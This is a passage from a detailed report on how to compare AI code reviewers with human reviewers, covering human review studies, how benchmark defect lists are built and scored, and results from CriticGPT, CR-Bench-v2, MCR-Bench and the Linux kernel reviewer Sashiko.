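SmartBear also read a low defect count the opposite way, as a sign of clean code. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added explanatory notes for their reviewers, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers less careful, but when it looked through 300 such reviews, it saw many reviewers disputing the notes and thinking about other parts of the code. It concluded that the authors had already found their own bugs. That may be right, but a low count can't show whether the reviewing was poor or the code was clean unless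 someone knows how many defects the code contained.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) had better data for this question in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers trained in the Personal Software Process, in which people log their own time and defects. From these data they could calculate the share of known defects that a review removed. Slower reviews removed a larger share, even after allowing for differences in developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code.

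These developers were reviewing their own programs, so they knew the code well but still had the misunderstandings they had when they wrote it. The defects may also have been easier to find than those in a pull request. Mäntylä and Lassenius excluded two other sets of Personal Software Process data from their comparison because those reviews took place before compilation and caught many syntax errors, which a compiler would have reported anyway.

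Kemerer and Paulk's result suggests that speed probably matters, but neither study establishes a precise limit. Fagan's teams at Aetna, after all, read 539 statements an hour. A 24-line change is well inside any of the proposed limits, so size is mainly a concern for large changes. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell noticeably only in changes of about 20 files or more. A baseline should therefore report recall separately for small and large changes.

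### Bad names and bad indentation

Untidy code might also hide defects from reviewers. Albayrak and Davenport tested this in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections* (2010) with 88 first-year students who had taken two semesters of programming and had no experience of inspection. After a short training session, each student used a checklist to inspect one of four versions of a Java program about 100 lines long. Every version contained the same six seeded functional defects, and three versions also had defects in naming, indentation or both.

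| Version | Students | Functional defects found, of 6 | Recall | False positives per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 23 | 2.22 | 37% | 5.61 |
| 10 naming defects | 22 | 2.32 | 39% | 4.73 |
| 10 indentation defects | 19 | 1.79 | 30% | 4.74 |
| 6 naming and 4 indentation defects | 24 | 1.63 | 27% | 6.96 |

Students found about a quarter fewer functional defects in the two versions with bad indentation. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and indentation explained less than 5% of the variation between students. Bad naming had no significant effect on how many they found.

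The false positives are harder to interpret. Albayrak and Davenport report that the combination of bad naming and bad indentation raised them by 47%, but that figure is relative to code with only one of the problems. Relative to tidy code, the increase was 24%, because students reported more false positives in tidy code than in code with one problem. Perhaps the checklist led students to look for naming and indentation defects, and those with tidy code reported some that weren't there. The groups were also not fully random, because the experimenters seated students partly by course section.

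Even in the tidy version, students reported two and a half false positives for every functional defect they found. First-year students are a poor stand-in for professional reviewers, but this is one of the few experiments that measured recall and false positives in the same people. It also suggests that running the test code through an automatic formatter first would be an easy precaution when comparing people with an AI reviewer.

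### Security flaws

Five of Bacchelli and Bird's 570 comments were about security, which could mean that the code was secure or that reviewers weren't looking for security problems. A senior developer told the researchers about reviews in which someone had commented on the formatting but missed a security problem. Experiments with known vulnerabilities are more informative.

Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore come from how readily they report problems rather than how many they notice. A baseline that gives recall without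 false positives would favor reviewers who report indiscriminately.

These developers knew they were looking for security flaws, unlike a colleague reading an ordinary pull request. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) tested 146 participants online without first telling them to look for such flaws. Of these participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code failed to check data from outside before using it, a common and well-understood mistake that can let an attacker take control of a database. Participants found the flaw more often when the code made the possible attack visible. Many who had overlooked it found it once the researchers warned them of a vulnerability. Even then, 60 participants (41%) could not find it, so fewer than 59% had found it without help.

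Real reviewers don't know in advance that a change contains a flaw, but a team can ask them to pay attention to security. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues gave this instruction to some of their 150 participants. They report that it made detection eight times as likely. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the change.

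Taken literally, an eightfold rise in probability means that fewer than one in eight reviewers found the vulnerability unprompted. The figure may instead be an odds ratio, the usual output of a statistical model for yes-or-no results, in which case a rise from 30% to 77% would also fit. Either way, the effect is very large for a one-sentence instruction. Many reviewers who miss a vulnerability seem able to recognise it but aren't thinking about security at the time.

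### A fair baseline

For ordinary bugs, none of these studies measured the recall of professionals reviewing everyday changes with known defects. In the nearest substitutes, Basili and Selby's professionals found 57% of the defects under easier conditions, and Albayrak and Davenport's far less skilled students found 37% in tidy code. Kemerer and Paulk's figure of "more than half" is for people checking their own work. These figures are a reasonable guide to how many defects a careful single reader might find, but they don't show whether an AI reviewer with 45% recall is better or worse than a colleague.

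An organisation that needs to know what its everyday review catches will have to measure its own reviewers on the same changes it gives the AI reviewer. To represent everyday review, it should give each change to one person who has reviewed that part of the code before, and allow roughly the time reviewers normally take. Formal inspection results are still worth quoting beside the outcome, because they indicate what people can do with more time and more readers.

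Security flaws need two human baselines, one from reviewers given no special instruction and one from reviewers asked to consider security. An AI reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities should be compared with the second group, because a comparison with the first would mostly measure the effect of the instruction. Neither group has a trustworthy general recall figure, because the experiments used a handful of vulnerabilities in small pieces of code, and recall depended heavily on how visible the attack was.

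The false alarm rate of everyday review is also unknown, though Google's logs suggest it is low. Most changes at Google receive no comment beyond the approval, and the Microsoft studies indicate that most comments aren't about defects.

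## Building the test: which defects count and who says so

To score its own reviewers and an AI reviewer on the same changes, an organisation needs a list of reference labels. The choice of list can affect the score more than anything the reviewer does. Greptile, which sells AI code review, reported that its product found 82% of the bugs in a set of 50 pull requests from five projects. The product scored 45% when a competitor, Augment Code, ran an evaluation on the same five projects. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, compared the published vendor tests and found that each vendor had come first in its own. Jai discloses writing for DeepSource, which is also a vendor.

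Greptile's and Augment's tests used different lists of defects. Qodo, another vendor, reports in *AI code review benchmarks* that Greptile looked for one known bug in each pull request, while Augment added other bugs that it found by manual review.

Testers get their labels by planting defects, tracing defects that escaped an earlier review, collecting human reviewers' comments, or asking experts to judge whatever the reviewers report.

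### Planted defects

Testers make a seeded defect by damaging working code in a known way, for example by deleting a check for missing data. They then know exactly what is wrong and where, and the list of defects doesn't depend on what earlier reviewers caught or missed. Seeding may be the only way to get enough examples of deliberate sabotage, because there are few past cases to collect.

The main weakness of planted defects is that they are often unrealistic. They tend to be small and local, and many follow patterns common in public code. They rarely come from a requirement the author misunderstood or a conflict with a file the author never opened. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on code that describes computer chips, reports that artificial changes of this kind hid bugs the models would have missed, and recommends real defects where possible. Some testers use a language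 model to generate the defects, as Qodo did for a test of 100 pull requests. This adds the risk that models are good at finding the kinds of bugs that models generate.

Code also contains defects that nobody planted, and a test that marks reports of them as wrong penalises the most thorough reviewers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a model to plant 150 errors in 30 test items and counted every other report as a false positive, even one that correctly identified an older defect.

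One compromise is to put a real bug back by reversing its fix. A programmer made the defect, and the repaired version can serve as a matching clean change. But a reversed fix contains little except the defect, so the reviewer knows where to look, whereas the change that originally introduced the bug may have run to hundreds of lines.

### Escaped defects

Testers can also start from a later fix and work back to the change that caused the problem. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this with SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes used to test coding agents. The researchers looked up which pull request had last changed the lines that each fix altered. They used a language model to discard defects that it classified as impossible to spot from the code change, and kept only fixes that led back to a single pull request. This reduced 2,294 cases to 584.

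The list is selective for several reasons. The last person to edit a line may only have reformatted it, and a fix that only adds a missing check has no old line to trace. The model may have discarded some defects that a person would have caught. Bugs that nobody has noticed or repaired are missing.

Still, these are real defects that got past the original human reviewers, which makes them the most relevant kind for oversight. But the list excludes every defect those reviewers caught, so their recall on it is zero by construction. In projects where an AI reviewer already reads every pull request, the list is also limited to defects that the AI reviewer missed, or that it flagged and the author ignored.

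### Comments from human reviewers

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, built their list from human review comments instead, starting with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. A language model picked out 595 that raised a specific problem anyone could verify. For 481 of these, the model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed once the author had addressed the comment. The researchers then gave each comment to a coding agent, asked it to revise the code, and kept the 234 comments for which the agent's revision passed the test.

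They ran the same procedure with comments from four AI tools, which passed between 20% and 32% of the tests. Their results table lists human reviewers at 100%, and they describe the difference as a clear gap between human and automated review. But they had already dropped every human comment that did not lead to a pass, which guaranteed the 100% score. They warn that a low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the comments were poor. Two annotators examined 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% useful.

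Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, also used human comments as the ground truth. Eight models found between 15% and 31% of the issues people had raised, and Kumar concludes that AI review is far below the level of human experts. Kumar also acknowledges that the study has no human baseline, and estimates a gap of 20 to 40 percentage points by assuming that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the issues. The paper cites Bacchelli and Bird for that range, but Bacchelli and Bird did not measure recall.

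A list of comments omits any defects the reviewers missed. Kumar also required at least two substantial human comments on each pull request, which excludes most changes that reviewers found nothing wrong with. A test without such changes cannot measure the false alarm rate.

### Why neither list compares people with AI

Suppose a change contains three defects, A, B and C. The human reviewer catches A before the merge. An AI reviewer reading the same version would catch B, which users run into months later. Nobody ever notices C.

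| List of defects | Human recall | AI recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human comments: A | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Escaped defects: B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| All defects: A, B and C | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The two reviewers are equally good at finding defects, yet each completely outscores the other on one of the lists. If human comments are treated as the truth, the AI reviewer's correct report of B even counts as a false alarm. Neither kind of test can compare people with AI, because the original human reviewers always have a recall of zero on the defects that escaped them and 100% on their own comments, however good or bad they are.

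New human reviewers reduce the bias, because they can score something other than zero or 100%, but they do not remove all of it. People with similar training will tend to notice and overlook the same things as the original reviewers. A list of escaped defects will therefore still make people look worse than they are, and a list of human comments will make them look better. Either list can be used to compare two AI reviewers, provided nobody reads the result as a score against people.

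### Expert judgement

Testers can collect reports from many reviewers and have experts check each one, rather than rely on a single review. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues from human comments on 200 pull requests and added reports from six models. At least two engineers judged every report independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. The experts accepted 1,114 more issues from the models, bringing the total to 1,505.

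So the human comments had left out a great deal. The longer list is still incomplete because it contains only what reviewers reported. It also favours the reviewers who contributed to it, since a model that reports the same things again has an advantage over a newcomer. Models supplied 74% of the entries, and all five models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues later scored were among the contributors.

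The original human reviewers would score 26% on this list, but the comparison would be unfair because nobody had asked them to write down everything they could find. Of the 1,505 issues, 626 concern maintainability and readability rather than defects.

Pooling works better when people and AI reviewers contribute on equal terms and the experts don't know whose report they are reading. When a later reviewer reports something new, the experts have to judge it and, if it is correct, add it to the list and rescore everyone.

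### What counts as finding a defect

A reviewer may describe a defect by its location, its cause or its consequence. For example, a function might return nothing when a customer has no orders, which makes a web page crash. One reviewer comments on the return statement, and another comments on the page and explains when it will crash. Either comment would lead the programmer to the bug, but *AACR-Bench* requires a report to overlap the listed lines and make the same point, so only one of these reviewers would get credit. Matching by location alone is too lenient, because a remark about a badly named variable on the faulty line would count as finding the bug.

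Most researchers have used a still weaker method, measuring how closely the wording of an AI comment resembles a human one. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that such measures dominated tests of comment writing and code revision. Most tests also had just one reference answer for each change. In an example from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, a human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both pointed out that the same line would crash on malformed input, but the AI comment scored zero on BLEU, a common measure of shared word sequences.

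Their own method tests the repaired code instead of comparing wording, but the tests can be too strict. In one pull request, a human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for an unlimited field type. Anthropic's Claude Code noticed the same limit and suggested a higher one. Claude Code failed the test, which checked the code for the name of the unlimited type. That may be a fair judgement of the proposed repair, but Claude Code had found the problem. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the text of the code in this way instead of running it.

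A more sensible rule for recall is to credit a report if the code's author could use it to find and repair the defect. The quality of any suggested repair can be scored separately.

How a test treats correct reports that are not on its list matters even more for precision. In Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' study, the four AI tools made 3,528 comments and together passed about 234 tests. Crediting each pass to one comment and counting every other comment as wrong gives a precision of about 7%. But annotators found 84% of a sample of the comments useful. "Useful" is a looser standard than "correctly reports a defect", so the true precision for defects probably lies between these figures. Kumar handles the problem better by sorting comments into those that match a human comment, those that are correct but unlisted, and those that are wrong.

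### Language models as judges

In recent tests, a language model usually judges whether a report matches a listed defect. It can recognise the same point in different words and get through thousands of comments cheaply. Khan and colleagues found that most tests using such judges had not reported how well the judges agreed with human experts.

The available checks on judge models are small. Kumar applied the written scoring rules to 30 comments without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 83% of them. Two judge models agreed with each other on 79% of 127 comments. Pereira and colleagues found that their judge matched the majority view of three experts on 72% of 60 comments. They also found that different judges mostly agreed on which reviewer was better but not on how good it was, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

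Adding more models does not guarantee the right answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some told to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a reported vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. Where a reported defect should produce a visible failure, running the code is better evidence than agreement among reviewers.

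A human reviewer may write "breaks on empty list" where an AI reviewer writes a paragraph with an example. A judge can easily tell the two apart and may give more credit to the fuller explanation. Testers can reduce this bias by rewriting all reports in one format before judging. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) uses a format for its reference labels that would suit this purpose. It is a card that records each defect's description, location, category and severity.

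### From 0.847 to 0.066

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a striking difference between artificial and real code. They tested five models in a study published in June 2026 and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this report's 100-change example, the reviewer has 40% precision and 60% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.48. The best of the five models, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on 100 synthetic samples and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. According to the study, synthetic tests may overstate ability by a factor of about 12.

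The synthetic samples came from planting 13 types of bug in eight code templates, and half were no more than five lines long. The real pull requests came from eight well-known projects and had a median length of 117 lines. A report matched a label if it gave the same file, a compatible type of problem and a location within five lines of the labeled one. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the unclear cases.

The labels for the real code are the weak part. All 50 pull requests were bug fixes, and an automatic procedure marked every block of code the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. The paper does not say that the researchers reversed the fixes before giving the code to the models. If they didn't, the models were reviewing the code after its author had removed the bug, and the right response would often have been to report nothing.

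There also seem to be too many labels. Haiku's hits and misses add up to 336 labels across the 150 samples. If each of the 100 synthetic samples had one label, the 50 real pull requests had 236, or nearly five each, though many bug fixes repair only one bug. A perfect reviewer that reported only one bug in each real pull request would then have 100% precision but 21% recall, for an F1 of 0.35.

The study contains a useful check on its own result. The researchers also ran Haiku on a test by the company Martian, which has 50 other real pull requests and labels chosen by people. There it scored 0.364, more than five times its score on the automatically labelled set. (Scores on Martian's test can also drift, because its list has grown from the 136 entries used in the study to 173, according to Qodo. Haiku found 56 of the 136, or 41%. If it found none of the additions, its recall would now be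 32%.)

Models probably perform worse on real changes than on planted bugs in tiny samples, but much of the fall to 0.066 may come from the labels. The study also can't separate the effect of real code from that of long code, because every synthetic sample had at most 40 lines and all but two of the real ones had 50 or more. Recall fell when a second model's findings were added to Haiku's. This should be impossible, since the combined set includes everything Haiku found, and it suggests a scoring error. One of the researchers works for VibeOps, a code review company whose prompt the study used.

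### Familiar code and changing answers

Models train on public code and may have seen the fix for a test defect and the discussion about it. Kumar reduced this risk by using recent pull requests and favouring less popular projects, and advises testers to use changes merged after a model's training data ends. That advice is hard to follow with escaped defects, because bugs can take months or years to surface, so the list of known defects for a recent change may not yet be complete. Private code largely avoids the problem for models, but a company's own reviewers may remember the change.

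An AI reviewer can also give different answers to the same question. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 28 of 167 wrong rejections of correct programs turned into acceptances on a second attempt. Testers should run the AI reviewer several times on each change and report the average and the spread. If they credit it with every defect found in any of five runs, they are measuring the five runs combined and should also count the false alarms from all five.

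### What a false alarm is

In the Lucent inspections, an issue counted as false if the author changed nothing in response. That rule is easy to apply, but it treats a reasonable question as a mistake if the code turns out to be sound. It also misses a false alarm when the author changes correct code just to satisfy the reviewer.

A Microsoft engineer who works on Linux considered this rule when comparing human reviewers with Sashiko, an AI reviewer of Linux kernel changes, and found it inadequate. Two people who discuss a question without changing the code may both understand it better afterwards. The engineer argues that a machine learns nothing from the exchange, while the author still has to prove that the code is correct, sometimes only because a maintainer insists on an answer.

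For scoring, a false alarm should mean a report of a defect where there is none, whether a person or a machine made it. A report can lead to a valuable discussion and still be wrong. The time authors spend on reports matters, and they can learn something from checking a machine's question too, but both can be measured separately. A question should count as a report if it would send a careful author looking for a particular defect. Otherwise, a reviewer could avoid false alarms by phrasing every report as a question.

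### How much reviewers disagree

Experts don't always agree on whether code is good enough. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones without being told which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them (95% confidence interval, about 54% to 80%).

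The rejected patches were not necessarily defective, and the maintainers were not necessarily wrong to reject them. The maintainers were looking at old versions of the code without the usual automated checks, and standards may have changed. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their objections were probably minor. But a test that counted every maintainer rejection as a defect would mark about a third of this previously accepted code as defective.

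Passing tests is not a sufficient label either. Even after allowing for their disagreement over human patches, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. Some had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Experts therefore need to judge a specific claim, such as "this function crashes when the list is empty", rather than whether they would merge the change.

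### A specification for a fair test

A fair comparison gives people and the AI reviewer the same task and scores them in the same way:

1. **Changes.** Use the same changes for everyone, with the same access to the repository. Include real escaped defects, seeded defects and clean changes, and report the results for each group separately. A clean change is one in which the adjudicators and later use have revealed no defect. How many changes are enough depends on the decision that the test has to support.
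2. **Reviewers.** Choose people who know that part of the code but have not seen the change, and test the AI reviewer in the form in which the organisation will use it.
3. **Time.** Set one limit for both. Forty minutes is close to the estimate for a typical change at Google and leaves room for the 20-minute average run of Anthropic's service.
4. **Definition.** Write down what counts as a defect before anyone starts, and give everyone the same instructions, including any request to look for security flaws. Record style comments separately.
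5. **Adjudication.** Put all reports into one format and remove the names. Have two experts judge each report independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and ask them to run the code where they can. If a language model does some of the judging, check it against these experts on both human and AI reports.
6. **Unlisted findings.** Add every confirmed defect to the list, whoever found it, and rescore all reviewers. Also report recall on the seeded defects alone, because the reviewers' own findings cannot change that list.
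7. **Repetition.** Give each change to several people and run the AI reviewer on it several times. Report the spread along with the average recall, precision and false alarm rate.

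## What AI reviewers score, and how that compares with people

In 2024 OpenAI compared people and language models by giving them the same code to review. Most later tests of AI reviewers have used more realistic code and newer models, but they scored the models against defects that earlier human reviewers had either missed or reported, which makes the results harder to compare with human performance.

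### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested two models of the GPT-4 generation as aids for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on those ratings, so a bug that the raters miss can distort the training. One model was ordinary ChatGPT, prompted for criticism, and the other was CriticGPT, trained to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

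The code came from ChatGPT's answers to programming requests and was mostly short pieces of Python. Contractors planted subtle bugs in these answers and described each one. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that a model critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. A separate set contained mistakes that ChatGPT itself had made and a contractor had already noticed.

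The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals. They took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, longer than the roughly 40 minutes a typical change gets at Google. Other contractors then rated the human and AI critiques without knowing who had written them.

Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The result for ordinary ChatGPT is more convincing, because CriticGPT had trained on bugs of the same kind and ChatGPT had not. Many of the bugs were also in the test partly because a model had trouble with them. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes, a set that favored people because a person had already caught every bug in it.

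McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and found that the contractors did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the right one, but also more likely to include a wrong one, and the contractors invented far fewer problems than the models did. Some of the models' lead in recall therefore comes from reporting problems more readily, as it did among the developers in Edmundson's security experiment.

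OpenAI also gave some contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft they could edit. These contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than those working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mostly served as a filter. The meetings at Lucent also filtered out false issues, but reviewers found about 30% of the defects there too.

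In a further experiment, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a contractor reread the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two rates do not show that CriticGPT is four times as good as a second human reader. Most of these answers were also not code.

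The comparison on planted bugs is fair but narrow, since nobody had to search a large project or understand how several files worked together. The contractors were experienced, but McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models. The models are now several generations old, though, and a current model would probably have a larger lead on the same task.

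### Defects that escaped human review

Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on full pull requests in CR-Bench-v2, published in November 2026. They used a subset of 174 escaped defects from 11 open-source Python projects, taken from a human-checked version of SWE-bench. They had four models each review the changes both in a single pass and with Reflexion, in which the model goes back over its own review to look for bugs it missed. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer whose underlying model Google does not disclose.

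The best systems found about a third of the defects. With Reflexion, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found 33.7% and the larger GPT-5.2 found 33.0%. For a set of 174 defects, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so these two scores are effectively equal. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

GPT-5-mini found 48.8% of the high-severity defects and GPT-5.2 found 45.8%, compared with 26% and 27% of the medium-severity ones. This is encouraging for oversight, which is mostly meant to catch serious faults. But judging from the overall averages, the high-severity group contains only about 40 to 75 defects, so either high-severity figure could easily be off by more than ten points. The two smaller models in the test, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, did not do clearly better on severe defects.

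There are two reasons to think a current AI reviewer would do better than 33%. GPT-5.2, the strongest named model in the test, is well behind the leading models of December 2026. The four models also worked from the diff and the pull request's title and description, without the repository access and code execution that had helped GPT-5 in OpenAI's own tests.

Some of the 174 defects may also have been impossible to find by reading, which would make the models' scores too low. Pereira and colleagues filtered out such cases only loosely. They in effect told their language model to keep any repair of a bug that an earlier change might have introduced, whether or not a reader could have seen the bug in that change. The scores could also be too high, because the bugs and their fixes are public and the models may have been trained on them.

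The 33% has no comparable human score, because the original reviewers score zero by definition on any list of defects they missed. The 57% scored by Basili and Selby's professionals is not a substitute, because they read under easier conditions and looked for faults that had not already escaped other reviewers. New human reviewers might find more than a third of the CR-Bench-v2 defects, or far fewer.

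Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide which changes to merge. A recall of one third is a good reason not to rely on these systems alone, but it doesn't show that human reviewers would make better merge decisions, since human reviewers had let through every one of these defects.

### Useful comments and missed defects

Gemini Code Assist missed more than 90% of the known defects, but 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments might well be satisfied. The two best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, had the same recall, but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini.

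The 78% is not directly comparable to the 65.5% of comments that Bosu and colleagues estimated were useful at Microsoft. The Microsoft estimate depended largely on whether the author later changed the code near the comment. In CR-Bench-v2, language models judged the comments, and Pereira and colleagues told them to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The models were given a description of the known bug but not the diff under review, so they had little basis for checking whether comments about anything else were correct.

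This may also explain a disagreement between the two versions of the benchmark. The first, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that Reflexion raised recall but added much more noise, especially with small models such as GPT-5-mini. In the second version, Reflexion improved both recall and usefulness for every model. Its instructions encouraged models to keep doubtful findings, and a judge that rarely labels findings as noise would not have penalised them much for doing so. The improvement in recall is better established than the improvement in usefulness, although GPT-5.2's recall rose by only three to six points, which was not statistically significant.

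### Review over several rounds

An author often revises a change and sends it back, so a reviewer has to remember which problems are still open. *From Static to Dynamic* introduced MCR-Bench to test this. It contains 2,269 review tasks from merged pull requests in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds each. The labels list the defects that human reviewers raised and whether each was new, open, resolved or reopened in a given round.

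Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score, with 63% recall and 58% precision, followed by GPT-5.2 with 56% and 62%. Both models' recall is well above that in CR-Bench-v2, but the tests are very different. By this benchmark's own classification, about 65% of its "defects" concern documentation, style, code structure or missing tests, which would not count as defects in this report. Haiku found 65% of the logic errors, close to its overall recall.

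A bigger problem for comparing these figures with human recall is that the models could read the earlier review discussion. When a human reviewer had already pointed out a bug and the author had not fixed it, a model could get credit for repeating the point. The 63% therefore partly measures how well Haiku followed the discussion. The original reviewers automatically score 100%, as on any list of human comments. The researchers also dropped pull requests they could trace to later bugs, which removed many of the cases where human review was known to have failed.

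MCR-Bench is more useful for showing how models fail over several rounds of review. Haiku's F1 score fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.48 in the seventh, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly between the same two rounds. Four programmers classified the models' errors and attributed 32.5% of false alarms to losing track of a defect's status, typically by reporting a fixed defect as new. Another 27.8% came from treating optional suggestions or speculation as defects.

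Models lost track of 25.1% of the missed defects between rounds. In 15.2% of cases, the model mistook a partial repair for a complete one, and in 6.5% it relied too much on what the developer said without checking the code. The last two failures are a particular concern for oversight because a careless or dishonest author could benefit from either. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer to check repairs needs to test it on incomplete repairs as well as on new code.

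The software around a model also made a large difference. GPT-5.2's recall fell from 56% to 34% inside PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, and Haiku's fell from 63% to 27%. The researchers suggest that such tools, designed for a single pass, lose information that matters in later rounds. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a product built on it will perform.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

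The largest test of an AI reviewer on escaped defects comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Gushchin (2026) announced the reviewer, which he and his colleagues at Google had built, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko reads the changes that developers post to kernel mailing lists. Its documentation now describes eleven stages, with separate passes to check things such as the change's purpose, the order in which the code runs, memory use, locking and security. Later stages merge duplicates, discard concerns that fail a check against the code, and write the report.

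When kernel developers repair a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" tag that names the earlier change responsible. Gushchin's team used an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent repairs with this tag to test whether Sashiko could find the original bugs. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributes the rise to improvements in the models, instructions and review procedure.

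The sample gives a margin of error of about three points. Some of the bugs, such as build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so the highest possible score is below 100%. If a fifth of the bugs were of this kind, Sashiko would have found 66% of the rest. However, the developers measured their own system, and the same input can produce different findings from one run to the next.

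The documentation for the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* suggests that the reviewer is in some sense "already above the human level" because people had missed all of these bugs. That does not follow, for the same reason as in CR-Bench-v2.

False alarms are less well measured. Sashiko's documentation puts them "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manual checks, and calls most of them a gray area. The figure is presumably the share of findings that are wrong and, if so, is close to the 22% of issues from the Lucent meetings that were false. Neither figure includes correct but minor remarks, so the comparison is fairer than most. But the Lucent figure covers every recorded issue, while Sashiko's comes from a few spot checks. In a reply to the announcement, Stoakes (2026) also estimated that about half of Sashiko's output on one series of changes was noise.

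### What 53% adds to human review

The kernel result can be used to estimate what Sashiko and human reviewers catch together, although it can't rank one against the other. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 60, close to the 57% for Basili and Selby's professionals. If Sashiko finds 53% of the 40 they miss, it catches another 21, which brings the total to 81 and leaves 19 undetected.

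In general, if people catch a share *h* of the bugs:

combined recall = *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.53

The combined recall is 67% if people catch 30% of the bugs, and 91% if they catch 80%. In each case, adding the AI reviewer cuts the number of escaped bugs by 53%, a substantial improvement that can be calculated without knowing the human recall.

The AI reviewer's own recall on all 100 bugs is still unknown, because it depends on how many of the 60 human-caught bugs it would also have found:

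| Share of the 60 human-caught bugs that the AI also finds | AI recall on all 100 bugs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 32% | 40% |
| 53% | 53% |
| 65% | 60%, equal to people |
| 100% | 81% |

The bugs that people catch are probably easier on average than those they miss, which would put the AI's recall above 53%. But human reviewers also catch bugs because they know the project's history or the author's intentions, which an AI reviewer may not know. The 32% row matches the best AI tool's score on human comments in the test by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues. They also report about 40% for current systems, presumably with all four tools combined. But those comments were not all about bugs, and the test was strict, so neither number is a reliable estimate of the overlap.

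Gushchin's team could fill the gap by running Sashiko on the first versions of changes that were corrected after human reviewers pointed out real bugs, without showing it the review discussion. Combining these results with those for bugs the reviewers missed would give the recall of both Sashiko and the human reviewers on all the known bugs.

The estimate of 81 also assumes that people review as carefully as before and that authors act on correct reports. The CriticGPT experiment gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, since contractors who started from the model's critique seldom added much to it. The "Fixes:" tags also cover only bugs that someone eventually noticed. If the AI reviewer is worse at finding those still hidden, the true total is lower.

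AI can find some of those hidden bugs too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to look for logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. It reports that the simplest methods worked best. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) says the work found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. Discoveries like these are good evidence that AI adds to human review even in widely used software, but they can't be used to calculate recall because nobody knows how many similar flaws remain.

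### Vendor leaderboards

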